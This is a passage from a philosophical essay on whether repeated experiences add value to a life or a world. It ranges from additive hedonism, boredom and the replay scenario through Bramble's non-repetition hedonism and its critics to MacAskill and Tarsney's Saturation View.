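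None of this proves hedonism. Kahneman and colleagues say that they do not endorse Bentham's view of pleasure and pain as our sovereign masters, and that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement has made experienced utility the relevant standard. Kahneman later lost confidence in that standard. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had gradually become convinced that people want to be satisfied with the story they remember of their lives more than to be happy from moment to moment. A hedonist can reply that people may be wrong about what is good for them, but the theorem does not support that reply.

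### Variety as a means to happiness

An additive hedonist can easily explain why people like variety. Satiation already gives her a reason to vary her activities, and boredom gives her another, because it makes a moment worse, just as a headache does. Bertrand Russell's essay *Boredom and Excitement* identifies two essentials of boredom. The bored person can't help imagining more agreeable circumstances, and his present ones don't fully occupy his faculties. Russell observes that running away from an enemy is unpleasant but not boring. A change of activity is a good remedy for boredom because it can remove both conditions.

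Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian hedonist, makes a similar case for a varied life in *Methods of Ethics*. He writes that people lose happiness when they let some of their faculties wither from lack of use, because this leaves them without enough variety of feelings or activities. He values variety for its results, and he adds that the balance of functions needed for health can vary widely. How much variety a person needs is therefore a question of fact, and sometimes a person needs less. Kahneman and colleagues note that familiarity alone can greatly increase people's liking for things. Where this effect is strong, a hedonist would recommend repeating an experience, such as hearing the same quartet again.

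On this explanation, variety stops mattering for anyone whose enjoyment doesn't fade.

### Proposals to remove boredom

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the philosopher David Pearce (1995) proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering and replace the motives that evolution gave us with ones based entirely on degrees of well-being. Boredom would go too, since it is unpleasant. *The End of Suffering*, in Philosophy Now, reports that Pearce answers doubts about lasting happiness by pointing to people with lifelong depression and asking why, if someone can be unhappy all the time, no one could be happy all the time. The comparison counts against the idea that happiness has to fade, but it concerns a person's general mood, so it doesn't show that one concert could please someone forever.

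Pearce wants "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", a phrase quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *David Pearce*, rather than maximum bliss for everyone at every moment. People would still feel better at some times than at others, so their feelings could guide them, but even the worst times would be good. A slight dip in enjoyment at her tenth concert might lead someone to go on a hike next, without her ever feeling bored. For an additive hedonist, however, each dip is a loss, justified only while the guidance leads to better moments later. A planner who already knew the best moment and could supply it safely would have no use for the dips. Pearce's gradients therefore delay the replay scenario, but they give an additive planner no lasting reason to avoid it.

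*Utopic Nightmares* proposes removing boredom, or giving people direct control over when and how they feel it. It argues that boredom has been useful, partly because it encourages scientific progress, but that a civilisation with little left to gain from new technology could do without it. If controlling our emotions took away the unpredictability that makes life exciting, the post says, we could change our need for unpredictability too. It then follows this reasoning to a world where everyone has the same ideal body, upbringing and personality, an idea its author admits to having felt some horror at. When a commenter says that people enjoy having friends who aren't clones of themselves, the author asks whether producing the same happiness directly wouldn't have the same effect, as it would for someone who values only moments.

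In *Tranquilism*, Lukas Gloor (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about boredom without making pleasure the goal. He holds that a moment is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving, which he defines as a conscious need to change something about her current experience. He lists boredom among the things that bother us in everyday life, along with thirst, itches and uncomfortable shoes. On his view, intense pleasure, meditative calm and absorption in a video game are all equally perfect if they contain no craving, so a contented person does not need new experiences.

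One of Gloor's examples is a person lying comfortably half-asleep at three in the morning. She learns that she could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life if she first walked through the cold for a minute. Afterwards she would go back to sleep and wake with no memory of it. He thinks it would be perfectly fine for her to stay in bed and miss this pleasure, because nothing is wrong with her present experience and so she has no need that the pleasure would meet.

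Tranquilism treats the replay differently from hedonism. If only the craving in a moment counts against it, all moments without cravings tie for the best, and a planner who adds up the value of moments has no reason to prefer a replay to a varied life, or the reverse. Gloor also argues that unconsciousness is as good as any experience without cravings, so she would have no reason to prefer either life to dreamless sleep. He intends tranquilism only as an account of the value of experiences, and he allows that other things, such as achieving one's goals, may matter too. Someone whose goals include a varied life could therefore accept tranquilism and still object to the replay, but she would no longer think that only moments have value.

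### Table legs and cups of tea

The novelist Greg Egan imagined a life of this kind in *Permutation City*. His character Peer lives as a computer program and has set up his mind so that a new passion takes over at random intervals. At one point he is carving table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and before that he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years. Each pursuit absorbed him completely while it lasted.

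Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Complex Novelty* and calls it "utterly horrifying", largely because the later legs teach Peer nothing. To an additive hedonist, only Peer's feelings matter, so a day of carving is as good as a day of writing opera if it satisfies him as much, and the random changes of passion add nothing. Several commenters on the essay defend Peer. One asks for some respect for the pleasure of doing things with no educational value, and another can't see why solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem is better than making one more table leg. A third suggests that Peer might find something crawling in the 89,402nd piece of wood and have to rethink his whole theory of table legs. This third defence gives up the hedonist's position, because it makes the carving worthwhile by adding something new.

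A milder version of the case comes up in the debate about whether anyone should want to live forever. Bernard Williams claimed that an immortal life would necessarily become intolerably boring. According to the summary in *Immortality and boredom* (Burley, 2008), his argument was that the desires that give our lives meaning are finite. John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 by distinguishing two kinds of pleasure. *Self-exhausting* pleasures are ones people don't want again once they have had them. For example, someone might climb a mountain to prove that he has overcome his fear of heights, be proud of it, and never want to climb it again. *Repeatable* pleasures, such as good food, sex and music, are ones people want again after a time. Fischer thinks that a suitable mixture of these need not become boring, even in an endless life.

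Fischer's answer depends on the pleasures being spaced out, since few people would want to eat all day. In this respect it resembles the model in which satiation fades with rest, and it supports rotating a fixed set of pleasures. It doesn't show that one pleasure could fill a life, or that the thousandth good dinner adds as much to a life as the first. A person can want the dinner and enjoy it fully while the value of her life as a whole hardly rises. Fischer's claim about boredom supports the claim that repeats keep their full value only if we assume that value follows enjoyment.

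Bostrom makes the same comparison with a cup of tea in his book *Deep Utopia*. *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the site Astral Codex Ten, quotes the passage at length. Bostrom suggests that a few decades of study might permanently use up the interest of Shakespeare's works, but that the enjoyment of tea renews itself. The 162,330th cup, on one's 200th birthday, may be no less valuable than a cup drunk a century earlier. (The number is one more than Peer's total of table legs.) Bostrom is writing about two values, enjoyment and interest, and only enjoyment lasts through the repetition. Someone who thinks that only moments have value would have to add that the loss of interest matters only if it makes the person's experiences less enjoyable.

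### The hundredth film and the hundredth life

In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asked readers how much they would pay to see a typical film once and to see it a hundred times, and how much they would pay to save one stranger's life and to save a hundred. In both cases, most people would pay far less than a hundred times as much for the larger number. We call the first pattern boredom and think it sensible, but many writers on rationality regard the second, *scope insensitivity*, as a bias to correct. Scope insensitivity means that our concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people affected. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky treats boredom as a gift to protect and scope insensitivity as an error, and asked what justifies the different treatment.

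An obvious reply is that we watch a film for our own pleasure, so its value fades when the pleasure does. The lives saved belong to other people, so the hundredth stranger's life matters just as much even if the rescuer has grown tired of rescuing.

This reply gets both of Dai's cases right, but it is wrong to distinguish them by who benefits. If I give a friend a hundred tickets to the same film, the hundredth ticket is worth less than the first, even though the benefit goes to someone else. If a lifeguard saves me from drowning a hundred times, the hundredth rescue matters as much to me as the first, even though the benefit is all mine. The cases differ in whether each repeat brings its full benefit to the person who receives it, and a friend who is bored with the film gets less from the hundredth viewing.

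That principle favours the additive hedonist once satiation is removed. If the hundredth viewing is as enjoyable as the first, it brings its full benefit, and the reason for discounting it is gone. Anyone who still discounts it must think that something besides enjoyment has run out. Dai himself concluded more cautiously that we should check whether our arguments for counting lives equally also apply to boredom. He expected that after careful reflection people would choose to reduce some of their boredoms without removing them all.

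Another reply is that lives and films have the same diminishing value but start from different points. Suppose n viewings and n lives each have a value of √n. A hundred viewings are worth only ten times as much as one, because the count starts from zero. Saving a hundred people in a world of eight billion is worth almost exactly a hundred times as much as saving one, because the curve is nearly straight over such a short distance. But the value of saving you would then depend on how many other people there are. On this curve, saving a life would have been worth twice as much when the world's population was two billion.

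A more promising reply is that different lives belong to different people. The hundredth stranger has only one life to lose, and saving the other ninety-nine does not make up for his loss. A hundred viewings of a film all belong to one person, who can reasonably ask what they amount to together. On this reply, it is consistent to count every life equally while discounting repeats within a life, even if they are fully enjoyed. Showing that the repeats are worth less requires the further claim that the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together, which the additive hedonist denies.

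### The objection from the replay scenario

The main objection to the additive view is that it endorses the replay scenario, which most people recoil from. Hedonists who accept the conclusion usually say that we imagine the case wrongly, picturing ourselves trapped in the same concert for the billionth time and desperate for it to stop. But the replayed moment is superb, so it contains no boredom. Neither of Russell's conditions for boredom holds, because the listener isn't thinking of anything better and the music fully occupies her. She also can't be aware that this is the billionth time, because the replays are identical and any awareness of the count would have to be the same in the first as in the last.

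Boredom is a kind of suffering, so a world without suffering would contain no boredom. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mistakenly argues that the more suffering we eliminate, the more long-term boredom we will have. *Wirehead Hedonism*, a page on Pearce's website HedWeb, describes a similar mistake, in which people reduce any plan to end suffering to a misleading stereotype such as soma, the pleasure drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

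Our judgements of long experiences may also be unreliable because we seem to judge a painful episode by its worst and final moments and neglect how long it lasted. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and in a separate trial for 90 seconds, with the water warming by one degree over the last 30. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. If we judge pleasant episodes the same way, as some of the studies suggest, a thousand years of bliss may seem hardly better than an hour because we represent both by the same typical moment.

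This is a reason for caution about the feeling that later replays add nothing, but it has limits. The experiments used short episodes, none of which mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, and Kahneman and colleagues warn against generalising from them. They also found that people almost always chose correctly when they could compare a long and a short episode directly. People considering the replay scenario know how long it lasts, and many still reject it. Neglecting duration could at most explain why an endless replay seems no better than a short one, not why a replay seems worse than an equally long and pleasant life with variety.

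Some people also recoil even though they understand that nobody would be bored. In the comments on *Utopic Nightmares*, the author asks an objector whether he would accept a way to feel the thrill of discovery directly if there were no exciting truths left to discover. The objector refuses and says he would literally prefer death. He also considers living in a steady state, or in a finite cycle of states, morally equivalent to death, because he values creativity for its own sake. He knows the experience would be pleasant, so the hedonist can't explain his refusal by saying he mistakenly imagined it as dull.

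But his refusal is not clear evidence about repetition. He compares the artificial thrill to a drug that would make him happy forever, and when the author asks for his reasons, he says such a drug cuts you off from reality. Many people dislike the idea of happiness from a drug. In a poll for the BBC that Philosophy Now cites, 72 per cent said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. The poll didn't ask about repetition, and respondents may have objected to false happiness, to drugs, or to losing control.

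A better test would use real experiences that lack only novelty. Living musicians might play the same programme every night to a listener who has chosen to be there, is not deceived about anything, and enjoys each performance as much as the first. A hedonist would say that her life is no worse than an equally enjoyable life of concerts, friendships and mountain walks. Anyone who still thinks she is missing something has an objection that neither boredom nor deception can explain.

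## The view that variety makes a life better in itself

The listener who hears the same superb programme every night may be missing something, even though each evening is as good as the first. Any loss would lie in the evenings taken together, which is possible only if a whole life can be worth more or less than the sum of its moments.

### Organic unities

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought that a beautiful object is worth little or nothing if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness by itself is worth little too, but that awareness of a beautiful object is very good. He called wholes of this kind *organic unities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example from C. D. Broad in which the whole is worse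 than its parts, because two tunes that are each pleasing alone make a cacophony together.

Moore held that a part has the same value in itself wherever it occurs, and that only its contribution to the whole varies. A defender of variety can therefore say that the two concertgoers' identical experiences are equally good in themselves, but that the one that is a repeat adds less to the life it belongs to. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and thinks that the value of the part itself can change with its context. The halving rule is compatible with either account.

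A person can add up values and still accept organic unities if she is careful about what she adds. Suppose a whole contains three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, so that it is worth 60. Each pair of goods is also a part of the whole, and if she adds the values of the pairs (30, 40 and 50) to the 60, she gets 180. To avoid counting things twice, she needs a list of *basic* goods that leaves out everything made up of them. Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, points out that basic goods could include states that last for a long time, so a varied life could itself be on the list. William Frankena's long list of things that are good in themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, includes "adventure and novelty" as well as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Someone who believes in variety can therefore keep adding up values if she stops scoring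 each moment by itself.

### Variation and progress

Roderick Chisholm found the idea of organic unities in the work of Franz Brentano, who wrote before Moore. *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (Chisholm, 1986) explains and develops Brentano's theory. On Chisholm's reading, variation and progress are two ways a whole can be better than one would expect from its parts.

Carlson (2016) reports Chisholm's example of variation. Suppose that looking at a painting is worth, say, 10 points and listening to a piece of music is worth 8. Adding the points gives 20 for looking at the painting and then at an exact copy of it, and 18 for looking at the painting and listening to the music. Chisholm claims that the painting and the music may still be better together.

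Most people would enjoy the copy less than the original, so the example does not show that variety matters apart from enjoyment. Comparing two invented lives comes closer to showing this. Vera spends ten years playing the violin, ten years gardening and ten years studying mathematics. Mona plays the violin for all thirty years. Both enjoy every moment at 6 out of 10, and neither is ever bored. An additive hedonist must say the two lives are equally good, so anyone who thinks Vera's is better must value something besides enjoyment.

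That something may be knowledge rather than variety, since Vera understands mathematics and Mona doesn't. A fairer comparison would have both women play the violin for thirty years, Vera with a new composer every year and Mona with the same one throughout. Vera would still learn more music, but the difference in knowledge would be small. People who prefer Vera's life as strongly here as in the original comparison have some evidence that they value variety itself.

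To separate variety from progress, suppose that enjoyment now differs from decade to decade.

| Three decades | Enjoyment | Sum | Varied | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin, gardening, mathematics | 4, 6, 8 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics, gardening, violin | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | Yes | No |
| Violin throughout, enjoyed more and more | 4, 6, 8 | 18 | No | Yes |
| Violin throughout, enjoyed less and less | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | No | No |

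Reversing the varied life leaves its variety unchanged, because it still contains the same three decades. Someone who cares only about variety will rank both varied lives above both lives of violin playing, and will not care about direction. Someone who cares only about progress will rank the two improving lives above the two declining ones, even though one of the improving lives is monotonous.

Many people care whether a life gets better or worse over time. Bramble's *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* quotes David Velleman's comparison of a life that rises from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement with one that falls from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. Many readers judge the rising life more fortunate even when both contain the same total of momentary well-being. Velleman explains this judgment by the story each life makes. He thinks someone who learns from a misfortune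 has redeemed it, whereas someone who suffers the same misfortune and then reads an encyclopedia has only offset it, even if the two are equally well off at every moment.

These intuitions about progress don't support variety, and a person can consistently accept one good and reject the other. Bramble, for example, thinks that diversity in pleasures matters greatly. But he thinks it is ill-conceived to ask whether rising lives are better than falling ones, because he denies that anyone has a level of well-being at a moment that could rise or fall.

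### A hedonism about whole lives

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that even a hedonist can value variety. He defines hedonism as the view that if two beings feel the same pleasures and pains during their lives, their lives as wholes must go equally well for them in every respect. This definition allows the value of a life to depend on something other than the sum of its pleasures and pains, such as how many kinds of pleasure it contains.

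Bramble is a hedonist because he accepts the *experience requirement*, the claim that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what her experiences are like. If fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, he argues, it could benefit her after her death. But Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame did not make his life any less unfortunate. Bramble concludes that benefits must affect our experiences, and he thinks the best explanation is that they consist in effects on our pleasures and pains.

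He then turns to an old objection, that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs. In Fred Feldman's version, a man called Porky lives in a pigsty and spends all his time having sex with the pigs. Porky greatly enjoys this and never feels pain, loneliness or boredom, but he has no friends and knows nothing of interest. Most people think his life is worse for him than a normal human life, no matter how long he lives. Additive hedonism implies that his life would be better if it were long enough. If an ordinary person enjoys 10 points of pleasure a day for eighty years, her total is 292,000. If Porky gets 5 points a day, he overtakes her after 160 years.

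Part of Bramble's answer is that Porky's pleasures are weaker than they seem. He distinguishes how easy a pleasure is to notice from how pleasurable it is. Bodily pleasures are easy to notice because they come on suddenly, have a definite location in the body, and don't require us to attend to anything else. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through the whole of experience, and keep our attention on a friend or a book, so we may underestimate them. Even if this is right, it only delays the point at which Porky overtakes the ordinary person. If his pleasures are worth 1 point a day instead of 5, that happens after 800 years instead of 160.

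Bramble's argument from diversity is what could stop Porky from catching up at all:

1. A purely repeated pleasure, meaning one that brings nothing qualitatively new in pleasurableness into a person's life, adds nothing in itself to how well her life goes.
2. A life of purely bodily pleasures soon has little to offer except repeats.
3. So after a while, a longer life of this kind is hardly any better than a shorter one.

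On this view, the value of the pleasures in a life is the sum of the values of the *kinds* of pleasure it contains, with each kind counted once. Suppose the ordinary person experiences a hundred kinds worth 10 points each and Porky experiences twenty kinds worth 5 points each. Her total is 1,000 and his is 100, and his remains 100 even if he lives for a million years. Formally, this resembles the drone survey in which covering the same ground again earns nothing.

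To support step 2, Bramble says that getting to know one person feels different from getting to know another, and that the pleasure of learning algebra is quite unlike that of learning to ride a bicycle. A good novel can also give new pleasures on rereading. Chris Heathwood objected that Porky could move to new farms, try other animals, and take up bondage equipment and drugs. Bramble accepts that this might add a few kinds of pleasure, but thinks most of these changes would give Porky the same pleasures by new means, since he doesn't love the animals or appreciate the scenery.

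Step 1 is harder to defend. Bramble imagines passing a gardenia, his favourite flower, and being glad to be alive as he breathes in a scent he has enjoyed a hundred times before. It seems odd to say that this pleasure is worth nothing to him. He replies that many apparent repeats contain something new, as when someone drinks her usual coffee with a new friend. He adds that true repeats can still be useful because they relax us, cheer us up, and keep us going until the next new pleasure.

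Choi, in *Avoiding the Swine*, objects that anything that relaxes or stimulates us affects our experience, so Bramble ought to count it as a benefit in itself. But the experience requirement only rules out benefits that don't affect experience, and does not imply that every effect on experience is a benefit. Choi also repeats Willem van der Deijl's more troubling question of why only some pleasures and pains should matter if pleasure and pain are all that matter.

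Bramble replies to this kind of question that a hedonist may use facts other than a pleasure's intensity, provided they are facts about experience, and that whether a pleasure is new to a life is such a fact. This shows that step 1 is consistent with hedonism, but not that it is true. He also suggests, though he admits this is speculation, that we lose interest in familiar things partly because we sense that they have few new pleasures left to offer. Satiation counts against this, because a person's enjoyment of tea recovers overnight even though the tea has no more new pleasures to offer in the morning than it had the evening before.

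The main evidence for step 1 is therefore our reaction to cases like Porky's, and a hedonist can dispute what we are reacting to. Heathwood thinks we notice that Porky's life lacks dignity, virtue and achievement, and mistake this for a lack of well-being. His explanation fits Porky better than it fits Mona, whose years of violin playing are dignified.

### One day, a thousand times

In *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, Timmerman and Pereira (2019) call step 1 the *Non-Repetition Requirement* and ask what happens to repeated pains. If repeated pains still count, they argue, the view is deeply implausible, both because it treats pleasure and pain differently and because of what it implies about how to maximise well-being. If repeated pains don't count, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better for a person than a life of eternal suffering.

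Suppose one pleasant day is worth 10 points, one painful day is worth −10, and every repeat of either feels exactly like the original. The table gives the value of four lives of a thousand days each under four rules. The totals in the last column are rounded.

| Life | Every day counts | No repeat counts | Repeated pains count, repeated pleasures don't | Halving rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pleasant days | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
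| 1,000 painful days | −10,000 | −10 | −10,000 | −20 |
| 999 pleasant, 1 painful | 9,980 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 pleasant, 999 painful | −9,980 | 0 | −9,980 | −10 |

If repeated experiences don't count, the two mixed lives are equally good, since each contains one kind of pleasant day and one kind of painful day. This would be true even if the first person's pleasure and the second person's pain went on forever. A person who has had one day of each would have no reason, apart from side effects, to prefer repeating the pleasant day forever to repeating the painful one forever.

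If repeated pains count but repeated pleasures don't, suffering for ever is much worse, as it should be, but the view has strange implications for how to live. Suppose that every day of a person's life contains the same 10 points of pleasure and the same mild headache, worth −1. Each day feels wonderful overall. After n days her life is worth 10 − n points, because the pleasure counts once and the headache counts every time. Her life is worth 9 points after one day, 0 after ten, and −990 after a thousand. On this view, to make her life go as well as possible, she should end it after the first day or sleep through the rest, even though she would enjoy every day.

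### Pains that no longer count

In *Passé Pains*, Bramble accepts that repeated pains do not make a life worse. He starts from people who feel pain but don't mind it. After hundreds of flights, he is no longer bothered by the discomfort of turbulence, and many people feel much the same about injections or cleaning at the dentist's. Some monks have become indifferent to pain through meditation, and patients with asymbolia say that a pinprick hurts but smile and hold out their hand for more. Bramble thinks that such pains still feel bad but do these people no harm, that they have become "just more of the same", and that the people who feel them are right not to care.

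Gwen Bradford's rival explanation is that pain is bad because of how it feels, but that welcoming a pain, or being untroubled by it, can cancel its badness. Bramble objects that indifference to routine pains seems to be a mature response to the fact that they don't matter, and can't be the reason they don't matter. He adds that indifference to grief or loneliness may be a sign that someone is doing very badly.

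The two accounts disagree about someone who minds a familiar pain, and about someone who is untroubled by a pain she has never felt before. They agree that a familiar pain does no harm to people who don't mind it, so those cases can't settle the disagreement. The patient with her sixth migraine minds this familiar pain as much as ever. On Bradford's account, the migraine is bad for her. On Bramble's, it harms her only through its effects, such as despair or a ruined afternoon, and she is mistaken if she thinks the pain itself is making her life worse. Most people would agree with the patient.

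Bramble warns that we may not be imagining a true repeat, because long suffering usually gets worse or brings despair, and those changes are new harms. He suspects that the suffering of animals in factory farms deepens in this way. The warning is fair, but it makes the moral importance of an animal's thousandth day in a cage depend on whether that day feels different from the one before. If an animal had too little memory or imagination for its misery to develop, Bramble would have to say that the misery itself did it no further harm after the first day.

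He also denies that his view makes the value of a pain depend mysteriously on earlier events. Strictly speaking, he says, what harms a person is that her life as a whole contains some pain of that kind, so it is wrong to say that the original pain harms her and the repeat doesn't. This removes the mystery, but it doesn't change any figure in the table.

### Other ways out

One could let repeats count for less instead of nothing. Under the halving rule, the mostly pleasant life in the table is worth 10 points and the mostly painful one −10, so they are no longer equal. But a thousand painful days are then hardly worse than ten, and no amount of the same pain can subtract more than 20 points, so three new kinds of pleasure, worth 10 points each, would outweigh an eternity of it.

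A slower decline avoids that result. If the nth repetition of a day is worth 1/n of its original value, the harm of an endless painful life grows without limit, but so does the value of Porky's pleasures. If the ordinary person spreads her eighty years evenly over her hundred kinds of pleasure, she totals about 6,256 points, and Porky will eventually pass her, though it will take him more than 10²⁵ years. Anyone who thinks, as Bramble does, that Porky's life is worse than hers "no matter how long it lasts" has to reject this rule, though someone satisfied with a very long delay can keep it.

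No choice of rate can remove the conflict completely. Porky never catches up only if the total value of repeated pleasure has a limit, but endless torment outweighs every fixed amount of pleasure only if the total harm of repeated pain has no limit. A rule that treats pleasure and pain alike can't meet both conditions.

Saying that no two real experiences are exact repeats doesn't solve the problem, though Bramble relies on this to some extent when he discusses coffee and chronic suffering. If every small difference makes a pleasure new, Porky's pleasures are new as well, and a long enough life in the pigsty is again the better one. If small differences don't matter, a thousand very similar painful days count for little more than one. A defender of the view could make the value of a repeat depend on how similar it is to earlier experiences, but she would still have to say how good or bad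 a life of near-repeats is, and that choice is uncomfortable when the repeats are painful.

The case for accepting the asymmetry is stronger. A person in pain has a complaint at that moment, however often it has happened before, while someone who goes without one more familiar pleasure may have none. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism supports such a difference, since on his view a contented person doesn't need further pleasure. But Bramble can't easily use this defence. He ignores repeated pleasures because they bring nothing new into a life, and that is just as true of repeated pains. He would need a separate reason for counting pains, and would still have to explain why the woman with the mild headache shouldn't end her life after one wonderful day.

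Timmerman and Pereira think that Bramble can escape only by dropping the Non-Repetition Requirement. They point out that he would then lose his answer to the problem of simple pleasures in large quantities, and conclude that we should return to ordinary hedonism or give up hedonism.

### Well-being at a time

Bramble's treatment of repeats fits his wider belief that only whole lives can go well or badly. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* he argues that there is no such thing as being well off at a moment or for a week. He says that if a person's well-being at each time mattered in itself, her total good fortune would be the value of her life plus the value of its first second, and so on, which he considers absurd.

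Bradley replies that this is another case of double counting. If Connie and Tatjana each have 10 points of happiness, their happiness together is worth 20, and nobody would add that 20 to the two tens to get 40. Similarly, he thinks, the value of a day and the value of a life both come from the same basic goods, such as episodes of pleasure, and each of these should be counted only once. A day can therefore be good for a person without its goods counting twice toward how well off she is.

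He also asks why pleasures should make a life better if they have no value themselves. Bramble can answer that the presence of a kind of pleasure in a life is what has value. But Bradley's account of pain is simpler. A hedonist who accepts it can say on the thousandth painful day that the woman is badly off that day because she is in pain, and that this is a reason to help her. Bramble has to look for a new kind of pain, or for some effect on the rest of her life.

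Bradley's argument about personal identity raises a problem for the Non-Repetition Requirement, though he doesn't discuss repetition himself. He describes a person who splits into two, and notes that on some theories, convention partly determines which stages of existence belong to the same person. If those theories are right, convention also partly determines whether the thousandth pleasant day is a worthless repeat in an old life or a new pleasure in a new life, worth the full 10 points. A hedonist who counts each episode of pleasure by itself avoids this problem, because she doesn't need to know whose life it belongs to.

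None of this rules out the value of variety, because Bradley allows basic goods that take a long time. One could count every pleasure and pain in full and add a separate amount for variety. Repeated pains would then matter as much as new ones, and a thousand pleasant days would be far better than a thousand painful ones. The drawback is that enough repeated pleasure can outweigh variety. Suppose each kind of pleasure in a life adds 1,000 points once to the daily totals. The ordinary person gets 100,000 extra points and Porky gets 20,000, so he overtakes her after about 204 years instead of 160. The replay scenario would be worse than an equally pleasant but varied future, but if it went on long enough, it would still be better than any varied future of a fixed length.

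## The view that near-identical lives add less and less to a world

Enough repeated pleasure always outweighs a separate bonus for variety added to the ordinary total. The Saturation View, a theory by the philosophers William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney, avoids this by limiting how much value each kind of experience can add to a world. Unlike Bramble's rule about repeated pleasures, which applies to one life at a time, the Saturation View covers everything that anyone ever experiences.

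### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill sets out the theory in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that the research organisation Forethought published ahead of a joint paper with Tarsney. He begins with two worlds that contain the same vast number of people. In *Variety*, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two people are alike in body, personality, interests or achievements. The best lives are only a little better than the worst. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives exactly the same life. MacAskill thinks Variety is the better world.

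Most theories in population ethics, which ranks worlds that may contain different people, imply the opposite. Homogeneity has more welfare in total and on average, and it is perfectly equal. Two widely accepted principles are enough to put it first:

- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

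Suppose Variety contains three people with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. By Pareto, raising them all to 10 while leaving their lives otherwise as different as before is an improvement. The new world has the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. MacAskill responds by restricting both principles to comparisons in which the kinds of experience stay the same.

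Some readers doubt that the copies could be as well off as the original. One reader of Forethought's newsletter summary, also called *The Saturation View*, points out that the best-off person in Variety has friends who don't exist in Homogeneity. Copies who believe in these friends are deceived about most of what matters to them, while copies who know the truth live among duplicates of themselves and are probably bored. Variety may then be better simply because its people are better off.

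A hedonist can ignore the deception, since false friends may feel just like real ones, but many people think real relationships are good in themselves. MacAskill does not discuss this objection in *The Saturation View*, a later post where he answers comments on the draft. A commenter on that post suggests copying whole communities instead of single people, and thinks a universe full of copies of an improved Earth would not obviously be worse than a more varied one.

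Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, describes a case that tests this suggestion. A society sends ships to distant stars, each carrying frozen embryos that will grow into a colony of about a million people. It can split one set of a million embryos into identical sets and build many ships, or give every ship its own set and build fewer. Nobody lives among copies, so everyone can have real friends. Livermore also supposes that using identical sets produces more colonies, even allowing for the risk that the same disaster destroys many of them, and that the colonists don't mind having counterparts elsewhere. He still sees a reason to prefer fewer, different colonies. Neither deception nor boredom can explain this preference. It may be weaker than the preference for Variety over Homogeneity, because each colony already contains a million different people.

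MacAskill considers two other ways to explain the preference away, that variety is useful and that people who are unsure what has value should try several things. He thinks some of the preference remains after allowing for both. A moment more wonderful than anything humanity has yet felt might never happen because another moment scores very slightly higher and the world repeats that one instead. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss, but the example can't show that the feeling is independent of our long experience of variety being useful.

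### How a world gets its score

The theory starts with a space of *types*. The type of an experience is its qualitative character, which includes whether it is joyful or awe-inspiring, whether it involves sight or sound, how complex it is, and what it is about. How good the experience feels is not part of its type. Similar types are close together, so an evening of Haydn is near an evening of Mozart and far from a mountain hike.

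A good experience adds *intensity* at its own type and usually a smaller amount at the types nearby. In the Forethought draft, the intensity at a point s is

I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ)).

The sum runs over all good experiences. tᵢ is the type of experience i, uᵢ is its welfare, and d is the distance between two types. The function f turns welfare into intensity; by default, the two are equal. R is an experience's reach, which may be greater for better experiences. The function κ falls from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach.

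A second function turns intensity into *illumination*:

L⁺(s) = φ(I⁺(s)).

The function φ starts at 0, always rises, and approaches 1 without reaching it. It is also concave, which means that it never gets steeper, so each extra unit of intensity adds no more than the one before. Bad experiences have their own intensity and illumination, L⁻, which the theory calculates in the same way. The value of a world w is

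V(w) = ∫ C(s) L⁺(s) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) L⁻(s) dμ(s).

C(s) is a cap on what the point s can contribute, and μ measures the size of each region of the space. The caps add up to a finite total, which limits how good or bad a world can be. MacAskill also assumes that no single type covers the whole space.

In a simplified case, types do not overlap and w units of welfare in one type are worth w/(1 + w). Then 100 units in one type are worth 100/101, or 0.99, while the same 100 units spread evenly over ten types are worth 10 × 10/11, or 9.09. An additive rule gives 100 in both cases. No amount of welfare in one type is worth more than 1, so 10 units in each of two types, worth 1.82, are worth more than any amount in a single type.

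MacAskill's own small model has overlap between types. It arranges nine types in a three-by-three grid, with the middle cell for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. Every other experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all neighboring cells, including diagonal ones, so the welfare covers four cells from a corner and six from the middle of a side. The model uses the function φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

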